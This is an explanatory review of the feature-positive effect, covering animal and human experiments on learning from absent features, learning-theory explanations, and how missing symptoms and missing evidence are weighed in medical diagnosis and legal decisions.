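# The feature-positive effect: why people learn poorly from what is absent

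## What the effect is and how it was shown in animals and people

The feature-positive effect is the finding that people and other animals learn a rule faster when it depends on something being present than when it depends on that thing being absent. H. M. Jenkins and R. S. Sainsbury first described the effect in pigeons, in work published in 1969 and 1970. Experiments have also shown it in rats, cats, monkeys, honeybees, children and adults.

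Jenkins and Sainsbury's pigeons faced a key, a small panel on the wall of the test chamber that registered pecks. The key lit up on every trial, and on some trials it also showed a small black dot. Pecking brought food only when the dot was present for one group of birds, and only when it was absent for the other. A bird that had learned the task would peck only on the trials where pecking brought food.

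Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, set out the usual shorthand for the two arrangements. A is the stimulus present on every trial (the lit key), X is the added feature (the dot), and plus and minus signs mark trials with and without a reward. In a *feature-positive problem* (AX+ / A−), the dot appears only on trials with food. In a *feature-negative problem* (A+ / AX−), the dot appears only on trials without food, so its absence predicts food.

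Pigeons learn the feature-positive problem easily. On the feature-negative problem, they usually keep pecking at both displays despite long training, and Reberg and Leclerc write that pigeons "virtually never master" it. Sainsbury (1969) states just as bluntly in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Jenkins supervised, that the birds learn only when the feature is on the rewarded display.

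Animals can learn from what is absent, though it may take them longer. In one experiment in *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns* (2012), four pigeons earned food by pecking at images that contained a flaw in colour, and four others by pecking at images without one. All eight birds mastered the task, but the slowest bird in the feature-positive group learned it sooner than the fastest bird in the other group. The p-value was 0.029, the lowest the test can give for two groups of four.

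The result is odd because the two problems contain the same information. Both use the same two displays, and in both the display perfectly predicts whether food will come. The problems differ only in which display is followed by food. A feature-negative bird only has to learn that the dot means no food, and peck whenever the dot is absent.

### Absence as evidence

Pigeons may be right to learn more from presence than from absence, if presence is better evidence. We can check this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the *prior odds*, the odds given to the hypothesis before the observation, by this ratio gives the new odds.

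Suppose a sign occurs in 80% of cases where a hypothesis is true and 30% of cases where it is false. Someone who looks for the sign and finds it (a *present clue*) should multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 80/30, or about 2.7. Someone who looks and does not find it (an *absent clue*) should divide them by 70/20, or 3.5. Starting from even odds, the present clue raises the probability from 50% to about 73% and the absent clue lowers it to about 22%, so the absent clue is the stronger evidence in this example.

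Different figures would reverse that, and the absence of a sign that hardly ever occurs under either hypothesis is weak evidence. But no choice of figures makes presence informative and absence uninformative. Before anyone looks, the probability of the hypothesis is an average of the two values it could take afterwards, each weighted by how likely that result is. In the example, the sign appears 55% of the time, and 55% of 73 plus 45% of 22 is about 50, the starting probability. So if finding the sign would raise the probability, failing to find it must lower it. A doctor who counts a symptom as evidence for a disease must therefore count its absence as evidence against it, though Cherubini (2013) raises the concern that physicians may give such missing signs too little weight.

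People can reason from what is absent. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) describes two experiments in which people judged whether a gap in some data was a coincidence or part of a pattern. Their judgments followed a simple Bayesian model based on the likelihood ratio, in which a gap counts for more the less likely it is to occur by chance. But these people were given the gap to judge, while subjects in a feature-positive experiment have to discover for themselves that a gap matters.

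### The card experiments with adults

In 1980, Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst tested adults on a version of the pigeons' task. Psychologists generally credit them with establishing the effect in humans, although Sainsbury had reported it in children in 1971. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the typical procedure. Participants saw a series of cards, each with four symbols, such as a triangle, a square, a circle, a star or a letter. Some cards were "good" and some "not good". Participants guessed which kind each card was and were told whether they were right. They were instructed to work out, as soon as possible, the rule that separated the two kinds.

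Some participants had to learn that a card was good if it had a triangle, and others that a card was good if it had no triangle. Those with the presence rule needed 17.8 cards on average to find it, and those with the absence rule needed 62.9.

As with the pigeons, the absence rule is the presence rule with the labels swapped. "Good cards have no triangle" and "bad cards have a triangle" sort the pack in the same way, so anyone who asked what the bad cards had in common would have been looking for a visible symbol. Most people apparently did not ask that, or took a long time to do so.

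The effect also occurs when the feature is a relation rather than a concrete thing such as a triangle. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) used cards on which the feature was a match between two letters on one side, whatever the letters were. In each of three experiments, adults who had to learn that good cards contained a match needed fewer trials than adults who had to learn that good cards lacked one. People also tended to learn faster when the matching letters were closer together, so how easy a feature is to see matters too.

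All these tasks encourage people to look for a rule, so the asymmetry could come from how adults solve puzzles. Deubner and Lachnit (1994), in *Does a Feature-Positive Effect Occur During Classical-Conditioning in Humans*, looked for it in classical conditioning, which is learning that one stimulus predicts another regardless of what the learner does. They found a substantial effect there too, and their results only partly supported a rule-learning explanation.

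The effect is strong enough to show in a classroom. Tufts University's *Concepts*, a teaching page, describes an exercise in which students see two groups of digits side by side, choose one, and immediately learn whether they chose correctly. When the correct group is always the one containing a 4, the great majority catch on within ten trials, but when it is always the one without a 4, hardly anyone does within twenty. The page gives no counts, so this is a teacher's experience more than a measurement. Still, the students' failure can't be explained by the 4 being out of view, because it appears on every trial in the group next to the correct one.

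A similar effect seems to occur when people draw conclusions from their own behavior. In *The feature-positive effect in the self-perception process* (1982), 52 people rated cartoons; some responded to the funny ones and others to the unfunny ones. As predicted, people based their view of their own attitudes more on what they had done than on what they had refrained from doing.

### Rats and monkeys

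Experiments on pigeons pecking at lit keys for grain are a narrow basis for a claim about learning in general. Reberg and Leclerc tested the effect in rats, with a very different procedure. They taught 16 rats to press a lever for food, then presented a flashing light or a pulsing tone for a minute at a time while the rats were pressing, sometimes one signal alone and sometimes both together. For half the rats, the pair of signals ended in a brief electric shock and the single signal was safe. For the other half, this was reversed. The plus sign in the notation now stands for the shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so the drop in pressing shows how much each signal alarmed them.

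All the rats soon slowed down on the shock trials, but the feature-positive rats learned faster to return to normal on the safe ones and were clearly ahead from about the ninth day of training. Among the feature-negative rats, those given the light as the added signal caught up by the end of the 32 days, while those given the tone barely distinguished safe trials from dangerous ones until the last four days. The choice of signal therefore also mattered a good deal, and with four rats to a group, the exact sizes of the differences are not reliable. But the direction was the same as in pigeons, despite a different species, different senses and an outcome the animals wanted to avoid. The rats also did better than pigeons in that all of them made at least some progress on the feature-negative problem.

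The rats' difficulty shows that "learning from absence" is a slightly loose description. A feature-negative rat does have something to notice, an added signal that means safety. It has to connect the signal's presence with the absence of a shock, and the signal's absence with a shock. Baker and Murphy and their co-authors point out that when an outcome either occurs or does not, as in these experiments, there is a built-in perceptual, and perhaps motivational, asymmetry between learning what produces it and learning what prevents it. In three experiments with 133 people, they instead used an outcome that could move in either direction. They studied how several cues help or hinder one another and did not test the feature-positive effect itself, but their design would be a sensible way to test it.

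Reberg and Leclerc also recognised that a difference in intensity might explain their result. A light and a tone together are more intense than either alone, and animals learn more readily when the more intense of two stimuli signals a reward. If intensity fully explained the result, the effect would have little to do with presence as such. The experiments with monkeys help address this doubt because their displays, three green panels on some trials and two green and one red on others, differ in colour but hardly at all in intensity.

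*Feature-positive and feature-negative learning in the rhesus monkey and pigeon* (1980) reports on four monkeys trained on both problems, one after the other. They did better on the feature-positive problem, both in comparisons between monkeys and in comparisons of the same monkey at different times. Monkeys that started with the feature-positive problem did better on the feature-negative one afterwards, while starting with the feature-negative problem hurt later performance on the feature-positive one. Four pigeons showed essentially the same pattern, and results from four control birds that stayed on one problem throughout were evidence that the passage of time alone did not explain it.

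McCoy and Yanko (1983), in *Feature-positive and feature-negative discrimination learning maintained by negative reinforcement in rhesus monkeys*, trained 16 monkeys to press panels either to avoid a mild shock or to switch it off. The monkeys that had to switch it off at first seemed to show no reliable effect, because they pressed once the shock began, whatever the panels looked like. When McCoy and Yanko counted only the presses in the five seconds before the shock, the feature-positive animals did much better in both versions of the task.

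The monkey study reports an effect on final performance and not on learning speed, because the feature-positive monkeys reached the training criterion only slightly sooner and the difference was not significant. But the criterion was six sessions in a row with *stable* scores, which a monkey that learned nothing would also have met. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the feature-negative animals ended up performing worse, but rather weak evidence about how fast the animals learned.

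### How large the effect is within one person

Most of the human experiments gave presence problems to one group and absence problems to another, so they don't show whether the same person does worse with absences. Richardson and Massel tested this in 1982 by giving the same people both kinds of problem. According to Rassin, their participants found the presence rule after 39 trials and the absence rule after 59, a much smaller gap than Newman and his colleagues had found.

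The gap appeared only when the two rules concerned different features, such as the presence of the letter A in one problem and the absence of the letter E in the other. It vanished when people first learned that the presence of a feature mattered and then had to learn that the absence of the same feature mattered. Similarly, the monkeys found the feature-negative problem easier after the feature-positive one. Learners seem to have much less trouble using an absence once they know which absence to look for.

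Rassin designed a paper test that a person could complete in one sitting. It has ten pages, each with ten rows of symbols, and a cat appears in some of the rows. The task is to work out what predicts the cat. The predictor is the presence of a particular symbol on five pages and the absence of one on the other five. Eighty-two undergraduates took the test without a time limit. On average they solved 2.93 of the five presence problems and 2.52 of the five absence problems. The difference is statistically significant (p = .017) but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.5 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none.

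About 40% of the students did better on the presence problems, 20% did better on the absence problems, and 40% scored the same on both. The last figure can't be read as the share of people who are immune to the effect, because a student who solves all ten problems scores the same on both kinds, as does a student who solves none, and neither result shows much about how that student handles absences. Scores on the absence problems were spread almost as widely as a five-point scale allows, which suggests that many students solved nearly all of them or nearly none.

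This test might also show a smaller effect than the card experiments did for other reasons. Each page displays all ten rows at once, so students don't have to remember which symbols appeared earlier. Students are scored on whether they found the rule, not how long it took. The test also mixes presence and absence problems, so a student who has found one absence rule may start looking for others. Everyone got the problems in the same order, starting with a presence problem. That first problem had the highest success rate, 65%, while a presence problem near the end had 51%, no better than the absence problems around it. Because the order was fixed, it is impossible to tell whether this difference reflects practice or the difficulty of particular pages.

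To test whether proneness to the effect is a lasting trait, Rassin gave the test twice, five weeks apart, to a separate group of 66 students. The two sets of scores correlated at only .34, so the first score predicted the second poorly. Part of the reason may be that each score is the difference between two short tests, which makes it noisy. In a further group of 70 students, the score had no reliable relation to neuroticism, which Rassin had expected, and a modest negative one to extraversion, which he had not. The average student in each group did better with presences, as the older work would predict, but it is much less clear that one can identify individuals who are especially prone to the effect.

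### When a large feature reverses the effect

The dot on Jenkins and Sainsbury's key was small, and the size of the feature affects the result. In *Effects of feature size and pretraining on the feature-positive effect in pigeons*, Taylor (1975) used a black line on a white display as the feature. The feature-positive birds learned faster, as usual, when the line covered 0.5% of the display, but the feature-negative birds learned faster when it covered 7%.

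A line covering 7% of a display is still fairly small, so the ordinary effect in pigeons holds over a narrower range than the early experiments might suggest. Looney and Griffin (1978), in *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature*, report that R. C. Morris had found a similar limit the year before. In Morris's experiments the effect appeared only with a small feature on a relatively large background, not with a small feature on a small background or a large feature on a large one. Pigeons tend to peck at whatever best predicts food, and a bird pecking at one part of a large display may not see a small mark elsewhere on it.

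Looney and Griffin tested this idea with a loud tone, which a bird could hear wherever it was looking. Twenty pigeons saw a green light on every trial, and the tone marked either the trials with food or the trials without. When the tone sounded together with the light, the usual effect reversed. The birds for which the tone meant "no food" learned to tell the trials apart in under eight sessions on average. Of the five birds for which the tone meant food, two hardly pecked at all in forty sessions and the other three pecked very little.

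That reversal should be interpreted with some care, because the experimenters counted only pecks at the lit key, and a tone gives a bird nothing on the key to peck at. The three birds that did peck came to do so mostly on food trials, so they had learned what the tone meant. Taylor's result is harder to dismiss because the feature was on the display itself.

In two other groups of Looney and Griffin's birds, the tone came first and stopped when the light went on. The usual effect returned. Birds for which the tone signalled food took 4.8 sessions to reach the standard, and those for which it signalled no food took 8.6. The tone was as loud as before, but it had stopped by the time the bird had to decide whether to peck.

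## Why absences are harder to learn from

The experiments with larger marks and tones suggest that the effect depends partly on where a pigeon looks and pecks, and the oldest explanation is based on this behavior. That explanation works well for pigeons pecking at small marks. But the effect also occurs when there is nothing to peck, so psychologists have looked for other causes in how expectations change, in attention and memory, and in how rare most features are outside the laboratory.

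### Pecking at the signal

The pigeons peck at the best predictor of food, a habit psychologists call *sign-tracking*. Hearst and Jenkins used it to explain the effect in 1974, and Looney and Griffin set out Hearst and Jenkins's reasoning. Suppose half of all trials end in food. In the feature-positive problem, food follows the dot every time but follows the lit key only half the time, so the bird comes to peck at the dot. On trials without a dot, it can peck only at the plain key. Those pecks never bring food, so the bird stops making them.

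In the feature-negative problem, food never follows the dot. The best available predictor of food is the rest of the lit key, which appears on every trial and leads to food half the time. The bird pecks at that, gets food often enough to continue, and so pecks at both displays. It may well have learned that the dot doesn't lead to food, but to solve the problem it must also stop pecking at the rest of the key whenever the dot is there.

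Sainsbury tested three predictions of this account in his thesis. Feature-positive birds should peck at the feature, feature-negative birds should avoid it, and the effect should shrink when the display is compact, presumably because a bird pecking at the common elements then has the feature right in front of it. All three experiments supported the account. Taylor later recorded where pigeons pecked and found more mixed results. With the small line, birds that pecked more at the line tended to learn better. With the large line, training seemed to shift the birds' pecks in the same way, yet the feature-negative birds learned faster.

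Sign-tracking does little to explain the effect in Reberg and Leclerc's rats, which had no need to approach the added light or tone, or in adults sorting cards. Pigeons also show the effect when the feature is extra food that comes just before the key lights up and is gone by the time there is anything to peck.

A more general version of the idea, which does not depend on pecking, is that animals learn about whatever best predicts the reward, and in the usual experiment, things that are present are better predictors. Between trials the key is dark and no food comes. The dot is absent throughout these pauses, so its absence is a poor guide to food even in the feature-negative problem. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed the pauses. The key stayed green for the whole session. A small white square signaled food by appearing on the key for one group and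 by disappearing from it for the other, so the two signals predicted food equally well.

Pigeons still did better with appearances than with disappearances. When food periods were short, all seven birds in the appearance group made at least 90% of their pecks during those periods by the fourth day, compared with only one of seven in the disappearance group. The same thing happened with a tone, so the result can't be explained by the birds simply liking having a square to peck at. In a further experiment, Hearst and Wolff switched 22 birds from one arrangement to the other. Nine of the eleven that moved from appearances to disappearances got worse with both the tone and a light, and ten of the eleven that moved the other way got better with both.

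The birds that had to learn from disappearance did far better than pigeons normally do on feature-negative problems, so removing the pauses removed much of the difficulty. Hearst and Wolff also noticed in pilot work that birds learned very quickly from a bright red ceiling light, whether it came on or went off. But with ordinary signals, sign-tracking could not fully explain why disappearance was harder to learn from.

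### How expectations change

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a learning rule in 1972 that produces the effect without any pecking. Each signal has a strength, which can be positive or negative. The animal's expectation on a trial is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. After the trial, the strength of each of those signals changes by

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − expectation).

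The outcome is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. The rule changes a signal's strength only when the signal is present and the outcome differs from what the animal expected. In this simple form, the rule cannot give a strength to "no dot", so a feature-negative bird must instead learn that the dot itself signals no food.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, both strengths start at zero, and rewarded and unrewarded trials alternate, starting with a rewarded one. On the first trial of the feature-positive problem, the animal expects nothing and gets food, so A and X both rise to 0.2. On the next trial, A appears alone without food. The animal expected 0.2 and got 0, so A falls by 0.2 × 0.2, to 0.16. X was absent, so it stays at 0.2.

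In the feature-negative problem, A appears alone with food first and rises to 0.2. Then A and X appear together without food. The animal is disappointed by only 0.2, so A falls to 0.16 and X falls to just −0.04. Carrying on in this way gives the following strengths after each pair of trials:

| Pairs of trials | Feature-positive: A | Feature-positive: X | Feature-negative: A | Feature-negative: X |
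|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.29 |

The two displays differ only in X, so the difference in how strongly the animal expects food from each is the size of X. After five pairs, this difference is 0.53 in the feature-positive problem and 0.29 in the feature-negative problem, which takes ten pairs to reach 0.53. The feature-negative problem is slower because X can become negative only when the animal expects food and does not get it, and the animal cannot expect food until A has become positive. Reberg and Leclerc explained their rats' results this way.

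With enough training, though, the rule solves both problems perfectly. In the feature-positive problem, X ends at 1 and A at 0, and in the feature-negative problem, A ends at 1 and X at −1. This fits the rats, some of which caught up, much better than it fits the pigeons.

The advantage also depends on A's starting value. If A starts at 0.5 instead of zero, the two problems become mirror images, and the rule predicts that animals will learn them equally fast. Hearst and Wolff's pigeons had already spent several sessions earning food at the green key, equally often with and without the square, so A was presumably well above zero when the test began. They still learned better from the square's appearance. A's exact value after this training is hard to determine, but the result casts some doubt on whether the rule explains the whole effect.

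The rule also doesn't easily explain why a large feature can reverse the effect. A more noticeable feature is naturally represented by giving X a higher learning rate. Raising it to 0.6, while leaving A's at 0.2, gives gaps after five pairs of 0.86 in the feature-positive problem and 0.53 in the feature-negative one. Both problems get easier, but the feature-positive gap is still larger. Reberg and Leclerc's results contain a similar puzzle. Their feature-negative rats learned faster when the added signal was the light, which suggests that the light was more noticeable than the tone. The feature-positive rats should then have learned faster with the light too, but if anything they learned slightly more slowly.

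The Rescorla–Wagner rule is an *elemental* theory, in which each part of a display has its own strength. John Pearce proposed the main alternative, a *configural* theory, in 1987. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* explains that in this kind of theory, the animal learns about the display as a whole. What it learns about one display carries over to similar ones.

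Configural theory explains the feature-positive effect less well. In its simplest form, it predicts no effect, because the plain key and the key with a dot are equally similar to each other, so swapping which one leads to food should make no difference.

Another reason to take configural theory seriously is that people and animals can learn that two signals each predict an outcome alone but not together. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* gives this as an example of a task that requires more than adding up the signals' strengths, since two positive numbers cannot sum to zero.

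Soto, Vogel and colleagues, in *Generality of the summation effect in human causal learning*, describe a simple way to compare the theories, which is to train two signals separately and then present them together for the first time. If strengths add up, the response to the pair should be stronger than to either signal alone. Configural theory predicts a response near the average of the two. Hearst and Wolff ran tests of this kind. In two of their experiments, 18 of 20 birds trained on appearances pecked more at the new combination, but only 10 of 20 trained on disappearances did. The last experiment showed no clear difference for either group. The results therefore favour adding up for appearances, at least after shorter training, but give it little support for disappearances.

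Lotz and colleagues reviewed the human evidence in 2012 and concluded that "no single theory of learning can provide a wholly satisfactory explanation" (quoted in Rassin), unless one assumes that learners pay more attention to relevant stimuli than to irrelevant ones. According to Looney and Griffin, Hearst thought in the 1970s that the various examples of the effect might be only superficially alike and might need separate explanations.

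### Attention and memory

Someone who sees a triangle on a good card can immediately wonder whether triangles matter. They can wonder about a missing triangle only if they remember that other cards had one. Rassin describes this as the difference between recognising a stimulus and recalling it, and adds that an unlimited number of things could, in principle, be missing.

Two of the human results fit this explanation. The effect disappeared in Richardson and Massel's experiment when people had already learned that the same feature mattered, and it was small in Rassin's test, where people could look back at all the rows. But neither study was designed to test the explanation, and Rassin says nobody has tested it.

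Pigeons may not store absences in memory the way they store events. In *Coding of feature and no-feature events by pigeons*, Sherburne and Zentall (1993) gave pigeons either a feature (food or a yellow light) or nothing, and after a delay let them choose between two test stimuli. One choice was correct after the feature and the other after nothing. As the delay grew, accuracy fell more steeply on the trials with a feature. If the birds had remembered "nothing happened", they should have forgotten that as well. Sherburne and Zentall suggest that the birds remember features and choose the other stimulus by default, so a bird that forgets the feature chooses wrongly, but the default is correct when there was no feature to remember.

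Even when memory is not needed, people find an absence harder to see. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, asked eight students to say as fast as they could whether a display contained a target. In one condition the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its edge, among plain circles. In the other it was a plain circle among circles with lines. When the target was present, each extra item added 4 milliseconds to the search for the circle with a line and about 20 milliseconds to the search for the plain one. The students also missed 13.9% of the plain circles in displays of twelve items, while error rates were below 4% in all other cases.

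Treisman and Souther proposed that the visual system registers simple features across the whole scene at once, so an observer can tell that a line is present without working out which circle it belongs to. But when every circle except one has a line, detecting lines doesn't reveal the plain circle, and the observer has to check the circles one at a time. People who search this way and stop when they find the target look through about half the display on average, but they must look through all of it when there is no target. The search times match this pattern. Each extra circle with a line added about 39 milliseconds when there was no plain circle to find, roughly twice as much as when there was one.

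Unlike the people in the card experiments, these students knew what they were looking for. A delay of a fraction of a second also can't account for the 45 extra cards that Newman's participants needed to find the absence rule. The search results better support a narrower claim, that people are less likely to notice a missing feature and so less likely to consider it when working out the rule.

Language models have shown a similar weakness. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best average score was 71.2 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false alarms. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5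 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Putting a placeholder wherever something was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models process text. The models' attention mechanism picks out relevant pieces of the input, and a gap leaves it nothing to pick out. The researchers take the contrast between insertions and omissions as a sign that models fail for completely different reasons than people do.

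The contrast is weak evidence for a different mechanism, but the mechanism may well be different. Hearst and Wolff cite several studies in which people also detected additions better than deletions, though not under all conditions. The comparison also somewhat favored insertions, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or a piece of code. The placeholder result is more interesting because a placeholder turns an absence into a presence. A placeholder would probably help people too, for example an empty outline printed on each card where the triangle could have been.

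### Rarity

The preference for presence may be sensible in animals' natural environments, even if it looks like a defect. Hearst and Wolff point out that events important for survival usually involve something appearing, such as food or a predator. They suggest that the preference may be inborn, a possibility that Newman and colleagues had also discussed for humans. Chicks one to four days old already show the effect, though they have had very little time to learn it from experience.

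Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen make a similar argument from statistics. Most features are absent far more often than they are present, a condition they call *rarity*, and this makes presence the more informative observation. Suppose a sign occurs in 10% of cases where a hypothesis is true and 1% of cases where it is false. Finding the sign multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 10 (10/1), while not finding it divides them by only 1.1 (99/90). Starting from even odds, finding the sign raises the probability to 91%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to about 48%, so ignoring the sign's absence would barely change someone's estimate.

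When a sign is more common if the hypothesis is true, its presence is stronger evidence than its absence if the two percentages add up to less than 100, and its absence is stronger if they add up to more. Here they add up to 11. In the earlier example, 80% and 30% added up to 110, so the absent clue was stronger.

Rarity could explain why animals have the habit, but it doesn't justify using it in most of these experiments, where the feature typically appears on about half the trials. Hearst and Wolff's pigeons are a particularly good test. In the version with short food periods, the birds that learned from the square's disappearance had it in front of them for about 24 minutes of each 30-minute session, so its absence was the rare event. If they had adjusted to how often the square was present during the session, they should have found its absence as informative as the other group found its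 appearance. They did not adjust, or not enough, possibly because the square was absent for the rest of the day.

The habit becomes an error when a sign is common. If a sign occurs in 95% of cases where a hypothesis is true and 50% of cases where it is false, finding it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by only 1.9, while not finding it divides them by 10. Someone who attends mainly to what is present will then overlook the stronger evidence.

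Ignoring absences can also become an error when signs are rare, if enough of them are absent. Each absence in the 10% and 1% example divides the odds by only 1.1, but if the signs are independent of one another, about 24 absences cancel out one presence.

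## How people weigh missing signs in diagnosis

Most of the experiments described so far required people or animals to discover which feature mattered. Doctors usually know this already from textbooks, which list the symptoms of a disease, often with figures for how common they are. Their task is to judge which disease best fits a particular patient. Someone who is slow to discover that a missing triangle matters might still give it full weight after learning the figures, so the feature-positive effect in learning doesn't guarantee a similar bias in diagnosis.

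### Two decks of cards

Psychologists can test this with problems in which people know all the figures. Suppose an experimenter picks one of two decks at random and draws a card. The letters B and C are on the card, and D and F are missing from it. The letters occur independently of one another, with these frequencies:

| Letter | On this card? | Share of deck 1 with the letter | Share of deck 2 with the letter |
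|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 60% | 40% |
| C | Yes | 60% | 40% |
| D | No | 70% | 30% |
| F | No | 70% | 30% |

B and C each multiply the odds of deck 1 by 60/40, or 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 2.25, which gives deck 1 a 69% chance. But only 30% of the cards in deck 1 lack a D, compared with 70% in deck 2, and the percentages are the same for F. The two missing letters therefore divide the odds of deck 1 by about 5.4. All four clues together give deck 2 a 71% chance, so someone who considers only the letters on the card will pick the less likely deck.

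Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 18 problems of this kind to 126 students in Milan. The letters on the card always favoured one deck and the missing letters favoured the other. On average the two sets were equally informative, so the students had no good reason to prefer the letters they could see. The letters on the card favoured the correct deck in six problems, and the missing letters did in another six. In the remaining six the evidence balanced, so the correct answer was that both decks were equally likely.

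In the first of three experiments, students chose the right deck about 66% of the time when the letters on the card favoured it, but about 33% of the time when the missing letters did. In the problems where the missing letters favoured the right deck, 56% of answers named the deck that the visible letters favoured, so the students weren't guessing, even though guessing among the three possible answers would also have got 33% right.

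The first group of students saw only how often each letter appeared and had to work out how often it was missing, which might explain their mistakes. Cherubini and colleagues therefore gave a second group both figures, and a third group only the figures for how often each letter was missing. This didn't help. When the missing letters favoured the right deck, the second group answered correctly 24% of the time and the third 26%. The third group's result is particularly hard to explain this way, because these students could use a missing letter directly but had to do a subtraction to use a letter that was on the card.

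People could give the same answers by underweighting the missing letters rather than ignoring them altogether. In one problem, the letters on the card favoured deck 1 by about 122 to 1, and the missing letters favoured deck 2 by 405 to 1. Deck 2 was therefore the right answer, but the combined odds in its favour were only about 3 to 1. A student who took the missing letters to favour deck 2 by 100 to 1 would have given them a lot of weight and still chosen the wrong deck. The other problems in which the missing letters favoured the right deck were similarly close.

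Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of base rates and new information in an abstract hypothesis-testing task*, examined which information people used. Their 88 students solved ten problems in which each card had two letters present and two missing. The prior odds also varied. The experimenter chose the deck by drawing one of 20 tickets from an urn, and the students knew how many tickets named each deck. Some students also estimated, as a percentage, the probability that they had picked the right deck.

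The students' answers depended on the prior odds and on the strength of the letters on the card. Once the researchers accounted for these, the combined strength of all four letters did not help to predict the answers, as we would expect if the students had ignored the missing letters. But the visible and missing letters almost always had strengths that were opposite in direction and similar in size (a correlation of −.9), so the analysis could easily have overlooked a small weight on the missing ones. The most informative letter was also on the card in eight of the ten problems, so a student who looked only for the strongest clue would often have seemed to be ignoring the missing letters.

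### Doctors and missing symptoms

Rusconi and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and abdominal pain, who might have either a toxic infection or appendicitis. Vomiting and diarrhoea usually accompany the infection but are often absent in appendicitis, so a doctor who finds neither should lean towards appendicitis.

Studies conflict on whether doctors give missing signs too little weight, and some of the conflicting findings come from the same two researchers. In 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating possible cases of pneumonia at an outpatient clinic (*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*). The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom changed that probability.

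The researchers were cautious about this result because symptoms in real patients are correlated. If patients without one symptom always have another, a doctor who considers only the symptom that is present will also seem to be using the missing one. The deck experiments avoid this problem by making the letters independent.

Two years later, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1983), in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, reported nearly the opposite. Among patients with an acute cough, normal findings helped to predict whether an X-ray would show pneumonia, and they added information beyond the abnormal ones. Yet the clinicians' management of these patients reflected the abnormal findings (p < .001) and showed no detectable use of the normal ones (p > .75). The clinicians may have used normal findings a little, but the result is still fairly good evidence of neglect, because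 the researchers had checked that these findings were worth using.

The two results may be compatible. The 1981 study concerned the physicians' judgments of probability, while the 1983 result concerned how they managed patients, and a doctor may know what an absent symptom implies without acting on it. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead suggest several reasons for the neglect, including that "absent problems" are hard to think about and that patients mostly talk about what is wrong with them.

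Research on test results doesn't show a consistent bias against negative ones. A 2015 systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, describes four studies that compared positive and negative results. In two, people interpreted both kinds poorly. In one, they interpreted positive results correctly and negative results badly, and in another they did the reverse. A further study tested only a negative result, and 56% of its participants thought the disease *more* likely after seeing it. But a laboratory reports a negative result explicitly, so a doctor is less likely to overlook it than a symptom that the patient never mentions.

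Doctors may also overestimate the risk after a negative result because their estimate before the test was too high. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 physicians judged several cases. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, but the evidence supported 0.2%. A physician who starts at 10% and correctly divides the odds by five after a negative result still gets about 2%, which is ten times the correct probability before the test.

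### How strong missing symptoms really are

Giving less weight to absent symptoms is an error only if they should get more. The earlier argument about rarity suggests that absent symptoms are often weaker evidence than present ones, and measurements of real symptoms support this. Sensible Medicine's *Diagnostic Reasoning and the Accuracy of Findings in the History and Physical* collects likelihood ratios from a series of systematic reviews for about 250 symptoms and signs across 67 diagnoses.

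The median finding multiplied the odds of the disease by 3.4 when it was present and by 0.59 when it was absent. If the disease had a 50% chance beforehand, the finding's presence would raise that to 77% and its absence would lower it to 37%. Of the present findings, 28% multiplied the odds by at least five, while 12% of absent findings divided them by at least five. Doctors therefore have some reason to pay more attention to what they find than to what is missing.

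This is only an average, though. Tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen is probably the most widely taught sign of appendicitis, but in children its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. Finding it multiplies the odds of appendicitis by only 1.3, while not finding it divides them by about 2.2.

The paper's conclusion that a negative finding should rarely exclude a diagnosis is reasonable for a single finding. But with these median figures, only two or three negative findings would cancel one positive finding if the findings were independent. Real findings overlap, so it would usually take more, but a doctor who ignored every negative finding would still often be far too confident in the diagnosis.

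### Evidence that the police did not find

Courts face a similar problem when the police look for evidence and don't find it. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) describes an experiment by Eerland and Rassin in which 188 law students read a case file about a fistfight and estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty. Students who read only the basic file estimated 68% on average. When the file added that the police had looked for further incriminating evidence, such as fingerprints, and found it, the average was 84%. When the police had looked and found nothing, it was 67%.

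Finding the evidence raised the estimate by about 15 points, and not finding it lowered the estimate by less than two. But the difference was much smaller for evidence in the suspect's favour, and the overall advantage of found evidence was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). In a later experiment, 55 students revised their estimate after each new piece of evidence. They changed it by an average of 3.5 points when the police had found the evidence and 2.4 points when the police had not found the same evidence.

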